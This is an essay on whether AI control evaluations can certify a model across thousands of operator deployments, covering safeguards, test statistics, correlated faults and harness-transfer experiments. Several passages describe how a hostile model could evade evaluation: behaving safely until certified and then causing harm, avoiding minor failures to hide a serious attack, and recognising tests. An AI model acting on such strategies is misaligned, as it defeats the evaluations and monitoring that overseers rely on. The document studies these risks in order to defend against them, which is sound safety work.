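# Whether AI control evaluations can certify a model across thousands of deployments

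## Control evaluations, operators and what a certificate would claim

AI control is the part of AI safety research in which people plan for the possibility that a model they rely on is working against them. Without assuming that the model's aims are good or bad, they put safeguards around it, such as limits on what it can reach, software that monitors what it does, and people who review suspicious actions. They then run a control evaluation to test whether those safeguards would hold if the model tried to cause harm. A red team of people or programs plays the part of such a model in one defined setting, and the evaluators count how often the red team succeeds.

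Commercial models do much of their work for operators, the companies and people who run a developer's model in their own products or workflows. A bank connects the model to a payments system, a software firm gives it access to a code repository, and each writes its own instructions and decides how closely to watch the model. Usually nobody runs a control evaluation on the resulting deployment. A certificate is a stated claim that risk is below a limit, for a named system, under named conditions, for a named period. Whether a good result in one tested setting can support a certificate for other settings depends largely on which claim people have in mind.

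### How a control evaluation works

Before the test, the evaluators decide what will stay the same throughout: the tasks, the tools the model may use, the monitoring, and how many actions human reviewers can check. They also choose a forbidden outcome. To avoid real harm, they replace it with something harmless and easy to verify, such as copying a dummy file. The red team then studies the safeguards and looks for the best way past them. It supplies both the plan and the model that carries it out, which is often the model under examination with new instructions or extra training to make it attack.

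A control evaluation measures the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden outcome. If the red team tries several strategies, the relevant figure is the rate for the most successful one, since a hostile model would have no reason to pick a worse strategy.

The adversary in a control evaluation is the AI. A person tricking a model into misbehaving is a separate problem, and *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a textbook chapter on evaluations, lists confusing the two as a common mistake. The chapter also distinguishes control evaluations from two more familiar kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working malicious code when told to. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays honest when lying would benefit it. In a control evaluation, the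 evaluators draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, assume its inclinations are bad, and test whether the safeguards still hold.

A model's perfect record on propensity tests does not count in its favour in a control evaluation. The method is attractive because the people relying on the result need not trust the model to behave well, though they must trust that the red team attacks at least as well as the model would.

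A low attack success rate can have different causes, and whether the result applies to another deployment depends on the cause. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* names hard barriers (such as a machine with no connection to outside networks), monitoring that catches the attempts, and the model's lack of ability. A model that lacks the ability will lack it wherever an operator runs it, at least until the operator adds tools that make up for it. Barriers and monitoring are part of the deployment, so a new operator has to supply them again. If a model passed its test because of a disconnected network and an attentive review team, an operator who runs it with neither can conclude almost nothing from the result.

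The researchers who developed the method say they would ideally run the evaluation on the exact deployment setup, but that this is unsafe and expensive. Evaluators use a stand-in environment instead, and somebody has to argue that it is a fair guide to the real deployment. This argument is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

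*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the idea to models that might manipulate the people around them, sets out what the argument has to establish:

- The safeguards must do at least as well in the real deployment as they did in the stand-in. Evaluators can help this along by giving the model more freedom in the test than it will have in use.
- The red team's substitute must be at least as competent an attacker as the model itself.
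- The step from test to deployment must err on the side of caution. It has to allow for changed conditions and for an adversary that adapts, or else leave a safety margin wide enough to absorb them.

These conditions are hard to meet even for one deployment. With thousands of operators, someone would have to show that the stand-in was at least as hard to protect as every one of their systems.

### What an operator can change

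*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents in office settings, offers a compact way to describe what differs between operators. It represents an agentic system as S = (M, H, E). M is the model, the trained component that turns a context into text and, where the system allows it, requests for action. H is the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. E is the environment, meaning the files, databases, websites or accounts that those actions affect.

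The three parts work in a loop. Suppose the agent handles invoices. The harness shows the model an invoice and the current state of the accounts, and the model replies with a request to transfer money. The harness checks the request against its permissions and either executes or refuses it. If it executes the transfer, the money moves, which changes the environment. The harness then describes the new state to the model, and the next round begins. The model never touches the accounts directly, so its effects depend on what the harness allows and on the environment behind it.

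Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the same model can carry different risks under different harnesses. The reasoning hardly needs experiments to support it, though people have run several. A model that cannot write to files cannot corrupt them. A model confined to one folder can do less damage than one with access to the whole disk, and a full command line allows more actions than a short list of file operations. Memory has a less obvious effect, because a model that remembers weeks of legitimate work may treat a dangerous instruction as one more step in that work.

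An operator controls most of this. In the harness, the operator writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, sets the permissions, decides what the agent remembers and what the system logs, and chooses which actions wait for a person's approval. In the environment, the operator decides which data and accounts the agent can reach and whether it reads material from strangers, such as incoming email. The operator also arranges oversight, which has no separate letter in the formula, by deciding who watches, at what hours, and with what authority to step in. One full set of these choices is a configuration, and the resulting running system, including the model, is a deployment. The operator usually cannot alter the model. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, but the result is a different model, and a certificate for the original would not cover it.

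The human side differs at least as much as the software. The table compares a typical internal setting at a developer with a typical operator's deployment.

| | Developer's internal setting | Operator's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions? | The developer's own engineers, who can ask the people who built the safeguards | The operator's staff or a contractor, with end users adding requests of their own |
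| Who sees the logs? | The developer's staff, who can follow an action through the company's own systems | The operator's IT and security staff, if they have switched logging on; the developer sees at most the traffic to and from its model |
| Who answers an alarm? | People who know the monitor and expect it to go off | Whoever the operator has assigned, if anyone |
| Who can stop the agent? | The developer, which runs the model, the harness and the machines | The operator, by revoking the agent's access; the developer can cut off the operator's use of the model |

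Microsoft (2026) describes the right-hand column from a vendor's side in its account of Agent 365, a product companies use to track their agents. A company may build agents on several platforms, each with its own console and records, so its security staff have to look in several places to learn what is running. Once they connect a platform to Agent 365, they can see who owns each agent and which tools it uses. On some platforms they can also see what people asked the agent to do and what it did. They can set access policies and revoke an agent's access.

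The customer holds all of these powers. Microsoft adds that the features vary by platform and that some are still in preview, and a list of features doesn't show how many customers use them. When evaluators at the developer count an alarm as a successful defence in a test, they assume that someone reads the alarm in time and can act on it. That may be a safe assumption at the developer, but at an operator it depends on staffing, which the developer may have no way to check.

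### How many deployments there are

No public count of configurations seems to exist, but companies publish counts of customers and agents that give a rough idea of the scale. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. The total includes agents built on other companies' platforms. Some of the registered agents may be near copies of one another, and others may be idle.

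OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, published in November 2025, had claimed one million, counting every organisation that pays for business use. If the newer figure was counted the same way, it includes firms that only buy chat subscriptions for their staff as well as firms that build agents. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering gives a narrower figure. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with the company in the twelve months to September 2026, up from more than 950 in the previous twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers who spend that much have probably built something of their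 own on the model, and often more than one thing.

Take, then, an invented case that is modest by these standards. A developer runs a control evaluation of a new model as a coding agent on its own premises, and the result is good. It then sells access to 5,000 operators, each of whom gives the model 2,000 tasks a day:

| Type of deployment | Operators | Tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Payment assistants | 3,000 | 6 million |
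| Coding agents | 1,500 | 3 million |
| General assistants with access to email, files and a command line | 500 | 1 million |
| Total | 5,000 | 10 million |

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, says in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that the company's programming interfaces process more than 15 billion tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That is more than 21 trillion a day. If each task in the invented case used 100,000 tokens, the ten million daily tasks from all 5,000 operators would account for less than 5 per cent of that traffic.

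Seven in ten of these operators use the model for a kind of work the developer never tested. The 1,500 coding agents come closest to the tested setting, but their code, permissions and staff still differ from it. The payment assistants differ even more, because the red team probably didn't try to cause the outcome their operators fear most, which is money being sent to the wrong account.

### What the certificate would assert

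Let risk(M, c) be the probability that a single task under configuration c ends in a forbidden outcome, assuming that the model M is trying to cause one. If M has no inclination to do so, the actual risk from deliberate attempts is zero in every configuration. A control evaluation gives no information about how likely M is to have this inclination.

The evidence from the test concerns one configuration, the tested one, here c₀:

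risk(M, c₀) is low.

The certificate would assert something about a whole class of configurations, C, with a limit e:

risk(M, c) ≤ e for every c in C.

In the invented case, C might contain all 5,000 deployments, along with any that operators set up next month. The claim covers every configuration in C, so a single one above the limit makes it false. A limit e that looks strict for one operator can also be too loose for all of them together. If e were one in a million and the model tried to cause a forbidden outcome on every task, the limit would still allow an average of ten such outcomes a day across ten million daily tasks.

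Someone who calls a model "certified" may well mean only that most deployments are safe, so that risk(M, c) stays within the limit in, say, 90 per cent of them. In the invented case, that could be true even if all 500 general assistants were over the limit, since they make up the other 10 per cent, and they have the widest access of any agents. A claim about most deployments puts no limit on how bad the rest can be.

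A certificate could also mean that average risk across deployments is low. Suppose that 4,999 of 5,000 deployments carry no risk, and that in the last one the model would succeed once in every 1,000 tasks. The average is one in five million, well below a limit of one in a million, but the last operator could expect two forbidden outcomes a day. The average makes sense for someone adding up losses across the whole market, but it is of little use to an individual operator, who wants to know about one system. It also depends on the mix of customers. If general assistants make up a larger share of deployments and payment assistants a smaller one, average risk can rise even though nobody has changed the model or any existing deployment.

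A more promising reading is that deployments meeting listed conditions are safe. The conditions might name the permitted tools, the monitor, and how quickly a person must respond to an alarm. This is the full claim applied to a smaller class C, and it is weaker only because it doesn't cover deployments outside the listed conditions. Similarly, a lift's manufacturer shows that it is safe up to a stated load, and the building's owner has to keep within that load. Narrower conditions make it easier to find evidence for the claim, but they leave out more operators. Someone also has to check that each operator meets the conditions and still meets them after the next change of tools, which the developer's test did not include.

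At the far end of this scale, the class is a single configuration. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents act under common rules, proposes a certificate of roughly this form. The evaluators run their red team in the deployment's own context, approve a rule only if the failure rates fall below stated budgets, and certify again after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the rule. An operator who rewrote the agent's instructions every week would therefore need a new certificate every week. Evaluators can reuse the procedure for another deployment, but not the numbers.

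## What a clean test result can prove about untested deployments

Suppose the red team in the invented case never succeeds during the developer's control evaluation. This is the best possible result, and the developer might treat it as a fact about the model that holds for all 5,000 operators. Reliability engineers worked out most of the statistics for such claims decades ago. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions that are much harder to check.

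In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists three conditions a test must meet before we can use it to infer how a system will behave in use. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from luck. Its inputs must represent what the system will encounter in deployment. Good performance must also extend beyond the test items, because a model may refuse one wording of a dangerous request and comply with another. In a control evaluation, this means the safeguards must also hold against attacks the red team never thought of.

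Kaur works at the research arm of a security vendor and claims no new mathematics. Instead, the paper works out, before anyone runs a test, what a clean result would entitle a developer to claim.

### The rule of three

Let f be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that a single trial ends in the forbidden outcome. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is

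(1 − f)^n.

A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of f at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

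After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean trials give a limit of 1 per cent, and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty tests of that length would come out clean. This does not mean that the system is safe with 95 per cent probability, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

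Kaur also calculates how many clean trials a claim requires. The exact formula is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), rounded up, where f is the harm rate. This gives 299 trials for a harm rate of 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent, and 299,572 for one in 100,000. In a shorter test of 520 trials, a system with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of passing without a failure.

Kaur's main formula sets a different standard, which is how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Imagine two possible systems, one with harm rate f and a safer one with only a fraction r of that rate. Each clean trial is slightly more likely to come from the safer system, and over many trials these small differences multiply. To cut the odds in favour of the worse system to a fraction t of what they were, evaluators need roughly

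n ≈ −ln t / (f × (1 − r))

clean trials. Kaur sets r at one half, because safety reports most often claim a 50 per cent reduction in harm. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, halving the odds takes 138 clean trials and cutting them to a tenth takes 458.

The required number of trials grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer, and eventually exceeds any budget. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, even a clean result on all of them would not halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur advises looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

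The number of clean trials needed depends on how much evidence someone demands. A regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want those odds to fall to a hundredth. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, that takes 92,097 clean trials.

### What a red team's failure is worth

These sums suit a fixed list of prompts. A red team adapts as it goes, and Kaur extends the formula to cover it. Let a be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and b the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

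(1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose a red team can beat 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to beat a particular system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Evaluators using a fixed list of prompts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of producing harm from an unsafe system, would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reduce the odds by the same factor.

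Suppose another team beats 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes. One failed campaign by this team lowers the odds that a system is unsafe only to two thirds of their previous value. Five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. If the two success rates, a and b, were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence, because it would be equally likely with either kind of system. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them on real red teams. They still show why a developer that advertises its red team's high success rate against unsafe systems also needs to report the team's success rate against acceptable ones.

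To estimate a, evaluators need something they already know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. In a control evaluation, this could be a copy of the tested setting with an important safeguard switched off. If the red team fails there too, its failure against the full safeguards shows very little. According to Kaur, laboratories often build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them. Even a reported figure would be too high if the model under test, unlike the reference, recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

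Miscounting trials is another source of error. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent trial starts again with a different person or a fresh random seed, and carries nothing over from earlier attempts. A developer that reports 10,000 attempts may have far fewer of the independent trials the formulas require.

### Ten million tasks a day

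Suppose, generously, that the red team in the invented case was competent and made 10,000 independent attempts, all of which failed. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 successes in 10,000 attempts. If the model tried to cause harm on all ten million daily tasks, it would succeed 3,000 times a day at that limit, even if every deployment matched the tested one exactly. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000 a day.

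A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean attempts. To lower the limit to one expected failure a day across all operators, the red team would need about 30 million clean attempts, as many as the tasks the operators run in three days.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In their argument, an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for some time without a failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again without one. At ten million tasks a day, 10,000 tasks take less than a minute and a half. If the model began attacking on every task, someone who knew only the test result should therefore give even odds of a failure within that time.

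### What aviation and driverless cars have run into

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone ran AI agents. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

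A large fleet can justify a failure limit as strict as one in a billion, because risk accumulates across the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Risk accumulates in the same way for a developer whose model is used by thousands of operators.

Both papers examine ways around the problem, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six real programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. The largest faults tend to show up early, so later testing finds less and less.

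Another way is to rely on a good record. If a method of building safe systems has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is eleven in twelve, which is much too low for a system that must almost never fail. The formula also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. An operator who argues that its agent is much like one that passed faces the same problem.

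In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. An agent with 2,000 tasks a day is far from meeting either condition, since it receives inputs often and each red-team attempt takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

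In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before the cars went on sale.

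Ten years later, one company has driven almost that far. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. But the cars covered those miles as working taxis, so Waymo got this evidence only after people had started riding in them. It still does not have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

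In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND figures on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths because crashes are more common. About a million miles would then be enough, since seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. Evaluators could similarly count attempts that got past one safeguard and failed at the next. Bishop's method works as long as the share of crashes that kill people stays roughly constant. A hostile model could avoid minor failures and attempt only a serious one, so a low count of minor failures would be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a car.

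### Sampling deployments

The calculations so far assume that the deployments match the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment. The harm may depend on circumstances that almost never arise in the test but constantly do in deployment. For example, a red team confined to a code repository could make a million attempts without misdirecting a payment.

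Littlewood and Strigini had made much the same point about ordinary software. They wrote that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Nobody then knew how to measure how demanding an environment was, so nobody could use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

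Driverless cars are a recent example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and the comparison depends on how well people drive in each city. Still, the Phoenix figure would have been a very poor forecast for San Francisco.

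A developer could avoid extrapolating from one deployment by testing a random sample of them. Call a deployment unsafe if a hostile model would succeed there on more than 1 per cent of its attempts. The developer draws deployments at random from the full list and runs a control evaluation on each. If a share s of them is unsafe, the chance that m randomly drawn deployments are all safe is close to (1 − s)^m. This is the same expression as before, with deployments in place of trials, so the same numbers come out:

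| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Clean deployments needed | Unsafe deployments it still allows among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 per cent are unsafe | 59 | 250 |
| At most 1 per cent are unsafe | 299 | 50 |
| At most 0.1 per cent are unsafe | 2,995 | 5 |

These numbers assume a very long list of deployments. If the list has only 5,000, each draw shortens it noticeably, so about 2,000 clean draws would be enough to support the 0.1 per cent claim. The other two numbers hardly change.

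A claim about most deployments requires only a surprisingly small sample, and the sample size is about the same whether there are 5,000 deployments or five million. The claim that every deployment is safe requires testing nearly all of them. To rule out even a single unsafe deployment among 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would have to test 4,750.

The 250 unsafe deployments allowed by the claim that needs the fewest tests could all be among the 500 general assistants. A developer worried about this would sample 59 deployments from each of the three types, or 177 in all.

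The calculation requires a complete list of deployments and random selection from that list. A developer cannot sample a deployment that is missing from the list, and it may know its customers without knowing how many agents each one runs. If the developer tests only operators who volunteer, they will probably be more careful than average, so results from 59 volunteers would not support any claim about the rest.

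The test must also detect unsafe deployments reliably. If it detects only half of them, 59 clean results support an upper limit of 10 per cent, instead of 5, on the share of deployments that are unsafe, and the developer needs 119 clean results to get back to 5. By the rule of three, a red team also needs about 300 clean attempts in one deployment to show that the deployment's failure rate is below 1 per cent. That comes to about 17,700 attempts for 59 deployments and almost 900,000 for 2,995. If the developer set the threshold for "unsafe" at a failure rate of one in a million instead, each deployment would need about three million clean attempts.

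Finally, the deployments must not change after the sample is drawn. The sample represents only the deployments on the list that day, with the tools and permissions they had then. If an operator connects an agent to a payments system the following week, that creates a new deployment that was not on the list.

### Faults that every copy shares

All of these formulas treat trials as independent, but trials of one model seldom are. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research to tests whose items come in families, such as variations on one prompt. With k items in each family and a correlation of c between their results, evaluators divide the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1) × c. For families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 attempts in the invented case would then count as only about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 3,000 failures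 a day to roughly 10,000. Kaur calls this use of the correction a rough guide, but any positive correlation weakens a clean result.

Engineers once hoped to make software failures independent by having several teams each write their own program for the same job and using a voting mechanism to choose the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show why this was attractive. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

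The engineers John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program fails on is more likely to make another's fail, even if the teams never communicated.

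Copies of one model have much more in common than those 27 programs did. They have the same trained parameters, so a weakness in one copy is present in every other, although an operator's safeguards may keep it from doing harm. Even if every unsafe deployment is unsafe for the same reason, a random sample of deployments can still give a sound estimate of the share that are unsafe. But the estimate will be too low if the red team misses that reason.

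Suppose all 5,000 deployments have the same weakness, and there is a one in ten chance that the red team's methods cannot find it. Because the team uses the same methods in every deployment, the developer has a one in ten chance of getting 59 clean results and a false certificate. If the team's chance of missing the weakness were instead independent in each deployment, the chance of 59 misses in a row would be negligible. Testing thousands more deployments with the same methods would not reduce the one in ten chance of a false certificate.

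A shared fault can also concentrate failures in time. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean 3,000 every day, or none for about nine years and then a day when all ten million tasks fail because of a condition that affects every deployment at once, such as a faulty update. A red team that makes its 10,000 attempts in one afternoon has run only one trial for this kind of fault, because it has observed only one day. A single clean trial gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the daily probability of such a failure.

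Butler and Finelli warn that testing may never reveal such a dependence. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the programs for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the programs fail independently. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

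### Behaviour that changes after certification

Every calculation so far assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did in the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that without this assumption, no test of a system's behaviour, however long or well designed, can rule out a system that behaves safely until it is certified and harmfully afterwards.

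The theorem applies when three things are true of the certificate: the adversary can tell that it has been issued, nobody can withdraw it, and nobody inspects the system's work from then on. The adversary may be the model itself or an outsider with lasting access to the system. Under these conditions, for any test there is an adversary that causes, on average, at least

H(v − p)(1 − g)

more harmful events than the system would have produced without one. The symbols mean the following:

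- H is the number of tasks the system carries out after certification, with nobody inspecting them.
- v is the chance that a task ends in a harmful event when the adversary is active.
- p is the same chance when there is no adversary, since ordinary accidents happen too.
- g is the largest chance the evaluators will accept of refusing a certificate to a system with no adversary in it.

The adversary does nothing until certification, so the evaluators see exactly what they would see from a harmless system, and no analysis of their records can tell the two apart. The compromised system is therefore certified as often as the harmless one, with probability at least 1 − g. After certification, each of the H tasks carries an extra risk of v − p.

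In the invented case, one operator runs 2,000 tasks a day for a month, so H is 60,000. If v is 1 per cent, p is one in 10,000, and g is 5 per cent, the formula gives 60,000 × 0.0099 × 0.95, or about 564 extra harmful events. The worst adversary would cause at least this many, and possibly more, but a system with no adversary would cause none. The formula does not include the length of the test, so a longer or stricter test does not lower this minimum unless it also leads evaluators to refuse certificates to more harmless systems.

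A control evaluation avoids part of this problem because the red team's attacks give an estimate of v without waiting for the model to misbehave. If v is low, the whole expression is low, even for a model that has been waiting for a chance to misbehave. Strict limits on what an agent can reach also keep v low. But v depends on the safeguards, so it is higher for an operator with weaker ones, or for one that copied the tested setup and later switched off the monitor.

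The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to remove one of its conditions by continuing to monitor the system and being able to stop it. Singh proves that with a suitable monitor and a permanent stop at the first alarm, the number of harmful events beyond those expected at a chosen reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Four times as many tasks then allow about twice as many excess events, whereas an unmonitored system could produce four times as many.

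Singh also tried this on agents doing simulated banking tasks, against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Over 48 runs of 24 tasks each, monitoring cut the average number of security violations per run from 12.00 to 3.81. It raised no false alarms in another 48 runs without an active adversary. But the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs with an adversary, so the agents completed only about half as many tasks, and part of the drop in violations came from their doing less work.

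The guarantee requires trustworthy records of what the agent did, and it does not cover irreversible harm that happens before the alarm. It applies to each deployment only while someone is watching it.

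## Experiments that keep the model and change the deployment

Researchers can test part of the assumption that a model will behave the same way in untested deployments as in the tested one. They keep the model fixed, change the harness, instructions or rules around it, and measure whether its behaviour changes. Several teams did this in 2026. They were not running control evaluations, so their results are only indirect evidence about certification, but they show how well a safety measurement from one deployment predicts the result in another.

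### Two harnesses that changed little

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions to six leading models, once directly and once through each of three harnesses. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The questions came from existing benchmarks:

- 800 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias built on short passages about people. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the safe choice is then to say so.
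- 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.
- 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should refuse 125 of them and help with the rest.
- 500 opinion questions from users who have made their own views plain. The safe answer is the one that doesn't flatter the user.

In the ReAct harness, the model reasons, may use a simple tool such as a calculator, and reads the result, for up to five rounds. The second harness adds a critic, another copy of the model that reviews the answer before the first copy revises it. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call that leaves out the others, and combines the answers in a final call.

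The models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when called directly, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Gringras therefore fixed a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, and checked whether the plausible range for each difference lay wholly inside it. The range was a fall of 0.30 to 1.19 points for ReAct and 0.28 to 1.37 points for the critic, so both harnesses passed. A developer who had tested these models only by calling them directly could have predicted their average score in either harness well.

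The forecast is also fairly accurate for individual models. The table gives each model's percentage of safe answers when called directly, and the change in percentage points with each harness. Gemini 3 Pro's figures exclude the flattery questions.

| Model | Called directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
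| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

With ReAct or the critic, no model's score changed by more than 3.9 points. This is evidence for transfer, and it counts against the claim that every new harness makes old safety results worthless.

This result is weaker evidence for a certificate. A fall of 0.8 points means about one extra unsafe answer per 125 questions. The rate in everyday use would probably be lower, because benchmark questions are harder than everyday work. But equivalence within 2 points cannot support a limit of one in a million.

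The averages also combine gains and losses. With the critic, the share of truthful answers rose from 83.5 to 87.6 per cent. Accuracy on the BBQ passages that contain the answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. Only four of the twelve pairings of a harness with a benchmark met the 2-point standard.

### The harness that lost part of the question

Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, partly because it often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, a problem that has little to do with safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split one into parts, it usually left out the options. The calls that handled the parts therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to the original options.

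Gringras checked this on 200 questions by restoring the options to every call. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 fell from 176 to 146 and recovered only to 158, while Llama 4 fell from 158 to 143 and did not recover. The missing options therefore seem to explain nearly all of Opus 4.6's loss, some of GPT-5.2's, and none of Llama 4's, though restoring them also changed the wording of the prompts.

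The form of a question can affect results more than the harness does. In a separate experiment on matched questions, models resisted flattery in 33.7 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 per cent of open-ended ones. The two forms used different scoring methods, which may explain some of the gap.

An operator who uses this harness gets the behaviour Gringras measured, at least on questions of this kind. But few operators' tasks are multiple-choice, so the 7.3 points are a poor estimate of what would happen in a payments department.

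A certificate that allowed "map-reduce harnesses" would cover harnesses that can affect the same model's score very differently. In the version from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, every call includes the original question. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4 points in LangChain's version and 28 in Gringras's.

### Opposite movements behind a flat average

On the flattery questions, changing the harness to map-reduce had opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The share of answers that resisted the user's view fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent, a 35.6-point difference between the two effects. The overall share barely changed, from 33.8 to 34.2 per cent.

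A possible explanation is that models differ in which details they carry over into the sub-questions when they split a question. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Across all the models, 75 per cent of answers were flattering when the sub-questions contained such details, against 60 per cent when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

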